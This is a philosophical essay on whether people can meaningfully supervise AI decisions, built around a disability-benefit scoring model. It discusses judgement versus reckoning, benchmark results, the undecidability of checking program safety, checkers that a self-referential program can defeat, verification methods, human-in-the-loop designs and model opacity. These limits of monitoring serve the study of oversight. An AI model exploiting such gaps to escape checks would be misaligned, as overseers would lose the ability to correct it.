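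The argument is harder to apply to learned models. A deep network trained on old disability claims may contain no identifiable rule about work. It has learned from examples, which is also how Kant thought people sharpen their judgement. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, the organisation theorists Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) maintain that such systems still depend on predefined rules, since people must set the goal and the categories. This is true of the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, but the regress concerns rules for deciding cases, and that procedure is not a rule for deciding disability claims. The regress argument therefore distinguishes people from hand-written rule systems much better than from computers in general.

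### Smith on reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto who died in 2025, could accept most of this. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides AI into two waves. Researchers in the first wave wrote programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules, assuming that the world consists of discrete, well-defined objects. Second-wave systems, based on neural networks, find weak correlations among huge numbers of variables. Smith thought these systems did better because reality is far richer than our concepts. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes his comparison of reality to a group of islands. The number of islands depends on which outcrops of rock we count, and finer measurement won't settle that.

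Smith therefore can't blame the failings of learned models on their use of crude rules. Other critics of machine learning disagree with him about what these models lack. According to *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* in the London Review of Books, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis hold that general intelligence requires symbolic logic, which was the speciality of first-wave AI.

Smith argues that computers lack judgement and instead do what he calls reckoning. The word recalls Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reason is nothing but reckoning; Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* traces AI's original idea of intelligence to him. A reckoning system manipulates representations without understanding what they represent. People can read its output as being about disability claims, but for the system it isn't about anything. In his talk *Reckoning and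 Judgment*, Smith applies the term to both waves of AI. Judgement, by contrast, is deliberation that is fair-minded, ethically committed and suited to the situation.

Someone who judges must distinguish a thing from her representation of it and, when the two disagree, correct the representation to fit the thing. Smith called this deference. His example is a computer that receives an instruction to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A person could be fooled too, but Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish *this stick* from *whatever stick is in the drive*, so it has no way to recognize a mistake. A programmer could make it check serial numbers, which would detect the swap. Smith would presumably answer that a serial number is just another description, and that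 the computer still has no grasp of the particular stick the number is supposed to identify.

The benefit model has the same limitation. It cannot distinguish the 10 entered in the file from the hours the claimant actually works. The caseworker can suspect that the record is misleading and ring the workshop to check.

She must also care whether the record is right, which is the second half of Smith's requirement. Smith took this idea from John Haugeland, a philosopher who complained that computers "don't give a damn". Krishnan (2020) notes that both men, like Hubert Dreyfus before them, used Martin Heidegger's philosophy to interpret computing. Haugeland used science to explain this kind of caring. If a researcher's instruments show something that her theory rules out, she cannot accept both. She has to check the instruments, look for a fault in her technique and, if all else fails, give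 up the theory. He called her readiness to give it up existential commitment, because she may have to abandon the way of working on which she has built her career.

From the 1960s, Dreyfus argued that beginners follow rules, while experts see what a situation calls for by relying on a bodily and social familiarity that nobody can spell out. He used this account of skill to predict what programs would fail to do, and his opponents tested his predictions. A chess program beat him in 1967, and *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) included a section called "Nor Can Dreyfus" under the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess".

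Smith's notion of judgement ranges from the ability to take an object to be an object to wisdom, prudence and even virtue. Keer finds it hard to tell when Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is leaving a space for a future theory. This breadth matters for the five-step argument, whose premise (1) is that human judgement has F. If F is wisdom, few officials have it in their everyday work, and premise (1) becomes doubtful. If F is only the ability to notice that a record doesn't match the facts and investigate, premise (1) is safe, but it is much less obvious that no computer could have F.

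Smith left open the possibility that machines could judge. He expected people to share the world with synthetic intelligent creatures, and wrote of an "understander" that might be human or AI. But the computer scientist Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his verdict that no approach to AI, past, present or on the horizon, had even begun to address what building judgement would involve. He was rejecting the available methods, which supports only the weaker form of premise (2), that no system *now in use* has F. Mitchell thinks the verdict still holds for large language models. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports a similar view from Güven Güzeldere, a researcher on AI and consciousness, who remarked that these models confirm Smith's critique rather than overcome it.

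Smith concluded that unless a system is genuinely intelligent, we should use it only if we are ready to take responsibility for all the data, categories and inferences it uses. This standard is much stricter than the European AI Act's. It is hard to see how anyone could honestly accept that responsibility for a deep network with millions of weights.

### Could a machine care?

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it leads to. On this view, to care about a result is to notice threats to it, give up other things for it, check more carefully when more depends on it, and so on. Anything that functions in all these ways would care, whatever it is made of.

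In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) applied this approach to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and asked whether its concerns could extend beyond chess. A grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life, and we might blame one who refused. Dennett suggested that Deep Blue could enter the human world of injury and benefit if engineers expanded its concerns in this way. The difference between reckoning and judgement would then be a difference in range, which engineers could reduce.

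Smith's defenders answer that a system needs a self before anything can be at stake for it. Mitchell holds that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self. If having a self means having to keep oneself alive, this is the organisational account of agency again, and it is unclear why judging benefit claims well would require being mortal. If it means an inner quality that never affects behaviour, no overseer could detect it, and its absence would not change any decision to refuse a claim. The most useful reading is that caring shows in conduct, particularly in doing checks that nobody requested or rewarded. But a functionalist can accept that too, and would want to test for it.

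### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores bear on

Some versions of the claim about judgement predict what computers will fail at, and ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of these predictions. It is a collection of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning by trying things. Players score higher if they use fewer moves. People can solve all of the games.

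The best score for a leading model at the release was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's scores as 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness doesn't depend on which company made the model, so the foundation uses it for like-for-like comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure progress over time.

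These results count heavily against the Dreyfus-style prediction that a program without a human background will be lost in an unfamiliar situation where nobody has told it what matters. That prediction had looked excellent in March. A defender could point out that more than a third of the higher score depended on the harness, so engineers supplied part of the competence. This is a fair point about the model alone, but premise (2) in its strong form covers every computational process, including a model together with its harness.

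Smith's position implies no particular score, so the 0.50% never supported it. Nor does the 99.9% refute it, because he expected reckoning to become astonishingly powerful. Mitchell's claim is easier to refute. She writes that AI still cannot reliably deal with "everything else", meaning whatever lies outside its training. The games are only a small sample of that, but success in them is some evidence against her.

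The games also lack open texture. Each has written rules, and a program checks whether the player has won, so nobody has to ask whether a win *ought* to count as one. The caseworker has to decide whether a rule suits a case that its writers never considered, and no program contains the answer. A system could score 100% on the games and be either good or poor at such decisions, and the benchmark would not show which.

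### When reckoning replaces judgement

Moser and colleagues worry that people might stop exercising judgement, even if computers never learn to judge. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they understand judgement as working out what would improve a troubled situation, which takes imagination and empathy as well as reasoning. People discover which values are at stake as they judge.

Moser and colleagues argue that judgement and reckoning rest on different ontologies, or assumptions about what the world is like. Judgement assumes a "pragmatist" ontology, in which the world keeps changing and nobody can fully describe or predict it. Reckoning assumes a "principled" one, in which data correctly represent separate facts and values are fixed before the calculation starts. A caseworker can add up hours while judging a claim, but reckoning cannot include judgement. To build a value into a system,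 designers must turn it into something computable, and Moser and colleagues think that it then stops being a matter of judgement. They call this "ontological assimilation".

Moser and colleagues then argue that human control over reckoning is largely an illusion. They examine three ways of making AI responsible, taken from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. Designers can translate values into technical requirements or try to give the system its own ethical reasoning, both of which Moser and colleagues regard as assimilation. The third option is to bind developers by codes of conduct, but they cite evidence that such codes have little effect. They conclude that people who believe they are using AI as a mere tool already make decisions jointly with it, and that this changes their morality without their noticing. For example, people who use fitness trackers learn to think of health as a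 set of numbers, and children who use voice assistants learn to give orders without saying "please". They argue that calculation will gradually replace judgement if nobody resists.

The claim about ontologies is the weakest part. Moser and colleagues borrow the word "reckoning" from Smith, but they claim that all reckoning assumes neat, separate facts, an assumption he found only in first-wave AI. A model that estimates probabilities doesn't have to treat every entry in a file as certain. They also describe machine learning as either supervised, with labelled examples, or driven by rewards, which leaves out how language models first learn from unlabelled text. These objections don't affect Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement, because it concerns what a system is committed to rather than the format of its data.

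Moser and colleagues' case against control is about building values into machines. A caseworker who overrules a score of 0.31 and grants the benefit hasn't translated any value into code. Her judgement is at risk only if years of working with scores have dulled her sense of what matters in a file. The examples of trackers and voice assistants illustrate this predicted effect on people but don't measure it. If the prediction is right, an office might prevent the damage by having staff decide some claims before they see a score. The difference between judgement and reckoning therefore explains why losing judgement would be bad, but it doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. Moser and colleagues don't think it is inevitable either. They want organisations to keep AI to reckoning tasks, users to understand how a system turns experience into data, and business schools to teach judgement.

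In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) apply the distinction to legal decisions, arguing that machines decide fundamentally differently from humans because they give more weight to what is easy to quantify and cannot make moral or value judgements. In criminal sentencing, an algorithm can try to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, but it can't settle how much that risk should affect the sentence, and there is no correct answer to check the sentence against. Solove and Matsumi even see some merit in human inconsistency, since an inconsistent bias harms fewer people than one that a system applies to everybody.

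The benefit model illustrates the problem with weights, because its weight for hours of work reflects how earlier officials treated them, not how much they *ought* to count. If nobody questions that weight, the office continues its past practice, including whatever was wrong with it. This is a serious objection to leaving the weights alone, but it is less clear that it shows that all machines are unable to judge what a weight should be. A language model could propose a different weight and argue for it, perhaps quite well, though whether it should have any say is another question. Solove and Matsumi write only that algorithms are not *yet* ready for such decisions and might never be.

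### Offices that don't reflect

The parity objection is that human decision-makers have the same defect as machines. It is central to a recent exchange between two scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak (2026) argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even when it improves their predictions. His most philosophical reason is that it suppresses reflexive judgement, the capacity to ask whether a target is the right one and whether the usual categories still fit. He cites American welfare systems that turned away people who clearly qualified. A homeless applicant, for instance, might lack the fixed address that the intake form required, and the software could not treat homelessness as a reason to change the form.

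Przegalinska (2026), in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that human organisations also suppress reflection, and did so long before AI. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described in 1978 how organisations correct errors within their existing norms without questioning the norms. Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster traced how institutional routines kept people from recognising that something was going wrong. A clerk using a paper form with a compulsory address box might have rejected the same homeless applicant. Przegalinska adds that Jemielniak never specifies what makes human rationality "genuine". She also argues that algorithms sometimes help an organisation to reflect by making its pattern of decisions visible and open to comparison.

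The resemblance may have a common origin. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on organisations and AI, argues that both fields model decisions on the same long-standing idea of a calculation that serves given ends. Many offices were trying to reckon before they had computers. A caseworker who applies the eight-hour rule without thinking about it is reckoning in all but Smith's strictest sense, so replacing her with software would remove very little judgement from the process.

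Defenders can reply that having a capacity differs from using it. The clerk *could* have noticed that the address box was absurd, and some clerks would have, whereas the form could not. Smith called judgement the standard to which human thinking should aspire, so his view allows that people often fall short of it. This reply saves premise (1), but the homeless applicant gains nothing from a capacity that the clerk doesn't use. Anyone who recommends human decisions on this ground has to show how often officials reflect, and under what conditions. Przegalinska considers the evidence on systems that combine people and algorithms to be mixed.

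### Decisions that nobody should delegate

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to delegate certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers could do them. Weizenbaum was the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question obscene, because he thought a machine's intelligence, however great, would always be alien to human concerns.

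He also argued, more cautiously, that since we have no way of making computers wise, we should not *now* give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument would no longer hold if somebody built a wise computer, and good enough performance might persuade people that somebody had. His principled argument would still hold, and no benchmark score could count against it.

Weizenbaum's argument does need a moral premise, however, and acting on that premise can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose that a model wrongly refused two claimants in every hundred, and caseworkers wrongly refused six. An office that banned the model on principle would leave four more people in every hundred without money they were entitled to. Weizenbaum would have to say that having a human decide is worth these extra errors, or that the office owes people a human decision however many errors result. Many people would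 agree in the case of a prison sentence. A disability benefit is a harder case, and the four claimants might well prefer the model.

His view also implies that if a computer ought not to make a decision, the office would be wrong to let the model make it, even if an overseer could follow every step of the calculation.

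## What the theory of computation shows

A mathematical proof might establish premise (2), that no computational process has F, but no test of existing systems can. In the 1930s logicians proved that there are tasks no program can do. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose used this work to argue that no machine can do everything a human mathematician can. Other writers use it to argue that supervision itself is undecidable, meaning that no method can always tell whether a program will behave as it should. Undecidability would limit any supervisor, human or machine.

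### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated exactly enough for a machine to check each step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. This is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931. His second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

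For any such system S, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when S cannot prove G. If S proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in S, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore never proves G, which means that G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to attack the view that the mind is a machine. His argument runs as follows:

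- A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so with enough time and paper someone could write out its workings as a formal system S. The arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of S.
- If S is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
- A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
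- So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and her mind is not that machine.
- The same goes for any other machine that someone proposes as a model of her mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not remove the problem, because the result is a different machine with an unprovable sentence of its own. Lucas's argument also covers a machine with a rule for adding such sentences for ever, because the rule is part of a definite system, which has an unprovable sentence too.

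The standard objection is to the claim that the person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can normally prove this conditional itself. To assert G outright, she has to know that S is consistent. She may have good reasons to think that a textbook system of arithmetic is consistent, but here S is supposed to describe all of her mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent. If she is a machine, the second theorem implies that she cannot prove this. Lucas answered that this restriction does not apply to a mind that isn't a machine, which is true, but whether her mind is a machine is the point in dispute.

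Lucas also offered reasons for thinking that we are consistent. He argued that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they usually withdraw when someone points them out. An inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people are selective about what they assert. We also have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. These are sensible reasons for confidence, but an inconsistency could lie too deep for anyone to have noticed it. Lucas's example was naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians can also share a mistake for years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts that Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody refuted it until 1890.

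Penrose's version, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), assumes that some system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. Penrose takes her to know that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, although by assumption her reasoning goes no further than F′. From this contradiction, Penrose concluded that no such F exists. The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest step was her claim to know that she is sound, which is much the same difficulty as before. Penrose replied that soundness is required only of what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott found this notion too vague.

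Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that we might be machines whose program is too complicated for us to find its Gödel sentence. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. His theorems don't settle which is true.

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would not help critics of oversight. In it, a mathematician studies a machine's program from outside and recognises a truth that the machine cannot prove. She can assess the machine *because* she has a capacity that it lacks, which is the opposite of what the linking premise implies. Gödel sentences also have no bearing on whether help in a rehabilitation workshop counts as work.

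### Why no method can check every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, D. We could then write another program, G, which takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If D's answer is yes, G loops forever, and if the answer is no, G stops. Now we run G on its own text. If D's answer is that G will stop, G loops, and if D's answer is that G will loop, G stops. D is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

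Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost everything we might want to know about a program's behaviour. It covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, such as never returning the answer "refuse". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

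*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which applies the halting problem to the control of a superintelligent AI, explains that such proofs work by reduction. They show that a solution to the new problem would also solve an old one known to be undecidable. For example, we can take an arbitrary program and add an instruction at the end to refuse every claim. The combined program refuses a claim only if the original part stops. So a method that could always tell whether a program will ever refuse a claim could also solve the halting problem.

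Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that needs no self-reference. A short, readable program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, so a caseworker could understand every line of the program and still not know whether to allow it.

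He also shows that someone who watches for long enough will catch any program that breaks a prohibition, but no amount of watching can confirm that every safe program is safe. A duty to eventually answer every customer is even harder to check. In general, checkable evidence can confirm neither compliance nor violation, because there is always another customer, and a very slow answer looks the same as none until it arrives.

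These results rule out a single method that works for every program, but programmers can and do prove that some programs are safe. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a legal paper, misses this distinction when it argues that if nobody can predict whether a specific program will halt, the program involves no activity and merely executes commands. Turing's theorem doesn't show that halting is unpredictable for any specific program, and even if it were, it wouldn't follow that the program involves no activity.

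A supervisor can also restrict which programs may run. Linux has a verifier for small programs that extend its core. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any trustworthy checker of this kind must leave out infinitely many safe programs, but an office may not need any of them. Halting is easy to establish for the benefit model, since a weighted sum or a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes after a known number of steps. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is much closer to the situation in the theorem.

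Undecidability may also matter less for programs that nobody designed to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. A test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one among those whose status he could settle. He acknowledges that random programs are a poor guide to real software, but the result shows that worst cases can be uncommon.

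This limit applies to both people and computers. A program that checks other programs faces it, even though it is a program itself, and so does a person who follows a definite method. To exempt people, someone would have to show that human insight goes beyond every method, which Lucas and Penrose failed to establish.

### From a million cases to 10^90

Real computers have finite memory, and an office can impose a time limit. Questions about such systems are decidable in principle, but the answers may take too long to find.

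If the benefit model used 20 yes/no entries, there would be 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible files. A computer that scored a thousand files a second could score them all in under 18 minutes. The office could then, for instance, compare the 524,288 pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's sex and find out whether that entry ever changes the proposal. The answer would be complete even if the model were a deep network that nobody understood.

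With 300 yes/no entries, there would be about 2 × 10^90 possible files. A computer that scored a billion billion files a second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to score them all. The question is still decidable, because the procedure would eventually end, but nobody could finish it.

Sometimes the structure of a model makes exhaustive checking unnecessary. In a simple weighted sum, we can find the lowest score possible for a claimant with a given diagnosis in minutes, by choosing the answer that gives the lowest total for each of the other 299 entries. For deep networks, every known method sometimes has to check an enormous number of cases, although some networks are easier than others.

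A cleverer checker cannot always save time either. Pérez-Acle imagines a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the time limit, the program has time to prove it wrong. A checker that is always correct must therefore take roughly the whole time limit on some programs, about as long as running them in a sealed-off environment would take. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

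### Checking a result without redoing the work

A supervisor often needs to know only whether a particular result is right, and doesn't need to predict everything the system might do. Checking a result can be far easier than producing it, as the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed with an example in 1977.

Suppose a computer multiplies two square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B, and returns C as the product. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns. To check C, we choose a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiply B by *r*, multiply A by the result, and compare the list we get with C times *r*. This takes at most about three million multiplications. The two lists always match if C is correct, and they differ for at least half of the possible choices of *r* if C is wrong.

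Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If we choose *r* = (0, 1), then B times *r* is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C times *r* is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. If we choose *r* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the zero cancels the column that contains it. Two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

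The chance of missing an error is never more than one half, however large the matrices are. If an entry of C is wrong, the check multiplies it by a zero or one in *r*, and whatever the rest of *r* contains, at most one of those two values can make the error cancel out. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing a wrong answer is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For the matrices with 1,000 rows, those rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. These bounds hold however C was computed, and whether its errors are accidental or deliberate.

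Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, extend this to cases where the checker can question a much more powerful system that it doesn't trust. For example, suppose a woman tells a colour-blind official that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. If the balls differ, she can always tell whether he swapped them. Otherwise she has to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast checker can verify answers in this way for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take impossibly long.

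The colour-blind official cannot see the difference, but he can become almost certain that there is one. He still hasn't followed her grounds, so under premise (3) he would not have fully supervised her. But the example shows that checking can work even when the checker lacks a relevant ability, not just when he is slower.

All these methods work only if someone first specifies exactly what a correct result is. For Freivalds's test, C is correct if it equals A times B, but no such formula defines who is entitled to a disability benefit. The office could prove that its software always applies the eight-hour rule, but this would only guarantee that the software refuses the workshop claimant every time. Pérez-Acle notes a similar limit in his own model, in which the forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm.

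Parts of the decision do have a specification, so a program can check whether the office calculated the payment correctly, met a deadline or treated two files differently only because of the claimant's sex. But there is no specification for whether the ten hours count as work. If experienced officials agreed with the model, their agreement would be evidence that it was correct, but would not define correctness. This gap would remain if a person made every decision, because people have no formula for entitlement either.

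### The overseer as an oracle

If nobody can write down the standard of correctness, a program can ask a person when it needs to apply that standard. Computability theory models this with an oracle machine, a program that can send questions to a black box and receive each answer in one step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses oracle machines to model oversight, with human judgement as one possible oracle. In that paper, the oracle's answers are partly random, so the same question can get a different answer the second time.

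*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses oracle machines to classify ways of involving a person. The developer writes the program, and the person supplies answers that the developer could not program in advance. The paper does not assume that these answers are right, or even consistent. The main test is whether the program makes a "real query", one whose answer can change which results are still possible.

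In *trivial monitoring* the program makes no real queries. The caseworker can let the refusal go out or stop it, but nothing she knows about the workshop can alter the result. In *endpoint action* the program makes one real query and ends with her answer. It might show her the file and the score, and let her choose between granting the claim, refusing it and requesting a medical report. In *involved interaction* the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand. It might query whether the ten hours were paid, use her answer to select the next query, and continue until it reaches a result.

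This rests on a mathematical distinction between two kinds of reduction. A program that may ask the oracle only once and must return its answer unchanged can solve fewer problems than one that may keep asking and work on the answers. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction gets the most out of a given person. They admit that the mathematics leaves out something important about people. In theory, a fixed set of 20 yes/no questions is equivalent to one choice from a list of 2^20 (about a million) options, but a caseworker could answer the questions in a morning and would never get through the list.

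They also think that each real query makes the system easier to understand, because the system has to express part of its work as a question a person can answer, which splits one large black box into several smaller ones. This is plausible if the questions are good. A program that asked about the claimant's age, address and hours but never about the kind of work could involve the caseworker a great deal without helping her find the mistake. It could also ignore her answers. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this and warn that it is hard to prove that a set-up gives a person the influence it appears to.

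They consider trivial monitoring too weak to count legally as meaningful or effective oversight, and they want regulators to encourage involved interaction. They read the GDPR's current standard as endpoint action. In their view, SCHUFA's credit scoring began as a weak form of endpoint action but declined into trivial monitoring because lenders relied so heavily on the score.

Their example of trivial monitoring going wrong is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, faced criminal and civil liability, but the company was not held legally accountable. An earlier warning and an attentive driver might have prevented the death, so the case is poor evidence that people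 cannot, in principle, supervise computers.

The oracle model doesn't provide that evidence either. A program needs an oracle when its developer doesn't know how to compute the answer, either because no computation gives it or because nobody has yet found one that does. Chiodo and colleagues describe the person's task as one that "cannot be automated", but their explanation is mostly practical. If the developer knew how she would answer, he could build the answer in. A better program might therefore answer some of the questions now put to her, though Chiodo and colleagues also allow that she might still have to answer them for legal or moral reasons.

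Finally, they argue that more involvement makes responsibility harder to assign, and they call this trade-off unavoidable. When the caseworker makes one decision at the end, their contribution is clear, but after a long exchange it may be unclear which answer, or which step of the program, led to a wrongful refusal. They don't derive this from the mathematics, and "unavoidable" seems too strong. If the office kept a record, it could rerun the program with one answer changed. When the only question was whether the ten hours were paid, this would show whether the answer had made the difference. With forty linked questions, changing the third answer could change all the later questions, and someone would have to guess how the caseworker would have answered those.

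## Opacity and untranslatable representations

A process is opaque to a person if she cannot know or follow its steps or grounds. The limits of computation apply to both people and machines, but opacity could be a limit on people in particular. The version of the five-step argument that rests on human limits depends on opacity that no amount of time, training or explanation would remove, whereas many models are opaque for much more ordinary reasons.

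### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Jenna Burrell, an information scholar, distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Suppose the caseworker asks why the disability claim scored 0.31. The company that built the model may refuse to release the weights because they are a trade secret. If it does release them, she may not know how to read the code. Even if she learns, she still has to interpret weights that a training procedure chose because they fitted past cases, not because a reader could understand them. Burrell described this third kind as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

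A court order can end secrecy and a course can end technical illiteracy, so neither is a difference in kind. The mismatch is harder to classify because it combines two problems, the amount of calculation and its meaning. If the benefit office used a network with a million weights, a caseworker doing one multiplication a second for eight hours a day would need about seven working weeks to reproduce one score. For a language model with 100 billion weights, she would need more than 3,000 years without a break to reproduce a single fragment of a word. More speed would solve the problem of amount, but she might still have no idea what any of the multiplications had to do with the claimant's health.

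### Essential opacity

The best-known definition of opacity comes from a paper in the philosophy of science, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible to know them all. The simple weighted sum is opaque to the caseworker until she works it out with a calculator, but it isn't essentially opaque. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque, because no human can examine and justify every step.

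Humphreys calls simulations "essentially" opaque because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce *in practice*. He accepts that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, which would remove the opacity. Opacity that more speed or better mathematics would remove is not a difference in kind in the sense used here, although the word "essentially" suggests one. This probably wouldn't trouble Humphreys, who wants philosophers of science to pay more attention to what is possible in practice, but it matters to anyone who wants to use his definition to show that full supervision is impossible in principle.

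Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant. If they are large stages of the calculation, they are few and a scientist can often know their results. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart considers a revised definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, under which a simulation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct, but he finds it too narrow. It would also miss the caseworker's problem, because she has no reason to suspect the computer's arithmetic and wants to know why these entries should lead to a low score.

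Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also argues that opacity comes in degrees. On this view, there is no sharp boundary between processes that people can follow and processes that they can't, and it makes sense to ask how far a better explanation tool would reduce the benefit model's opacity. The tool might reduce it a lot without ever removing it.

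### Fazi's argument from incommensurability

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, of the University of Sussex, offers an argument that doesn't depend on the amount of calculation. In *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2021), she starts from AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. She takes it to show that computers can now form abstractions that owe little to human ways of thinking. Her argument can be set out like this:

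- A deep network finds for itself which features of raw data to use, instead of getting them from a programmer.
- These features are abstractions, because the network uses them to generalise from examples, somewhat as people use concepts.
- People would not, and could not, have formed the same abstractions.
- To communicate an abstraction, both sides need some common experience.
- People and computers have no common experience.
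- So their abstractions are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure, and an explanation that tries to translate the machine's abstractions into human terms may find that there is nothing to translate.

Fazi's main example is a network that learns to recognise a handwritten zero. A person might see a zero as an upright oval. The network receives thousands of scans as grids of numbers and picks out complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels. Fazi accepts that someone could, in principle, write out the whole calculation, but she doubts that doing so would count as understanding it.

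Fazi connects this with the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between traditional statisticians, who want a model that gives an intelligible picture of how nature produces the data, and people who work in machine learning, who mostly want accurate predictions. She thinks it is a mistake to expect a description from a model built only to predict. She is therefore sceptical of projects such as the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the American military research agency, which tried to pair models with interfaces that would translate their workings for users.

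If she is right, Burrell's mismatch includes a difference in kind. The caseworker could still fail to follow the model's grounds even with unlimited time. This is the best version of the argument from human limits, because the obstacle is what the model represents rather than how much it represents.

The claim about common experience is the weakest step. Zoologists don't navigate by echo, but by studying what a bat responds to and what it does next, they can explain how it catches a moth. They don't need to share the bat's experience to do this, though perhaps they can't know what echolocation is *like*. Similarly, a caseworker needs to know which facts lowered the score a benefit model gave and whether they should have. She doesn't need to know what it is like to be the model (if it is like anything).

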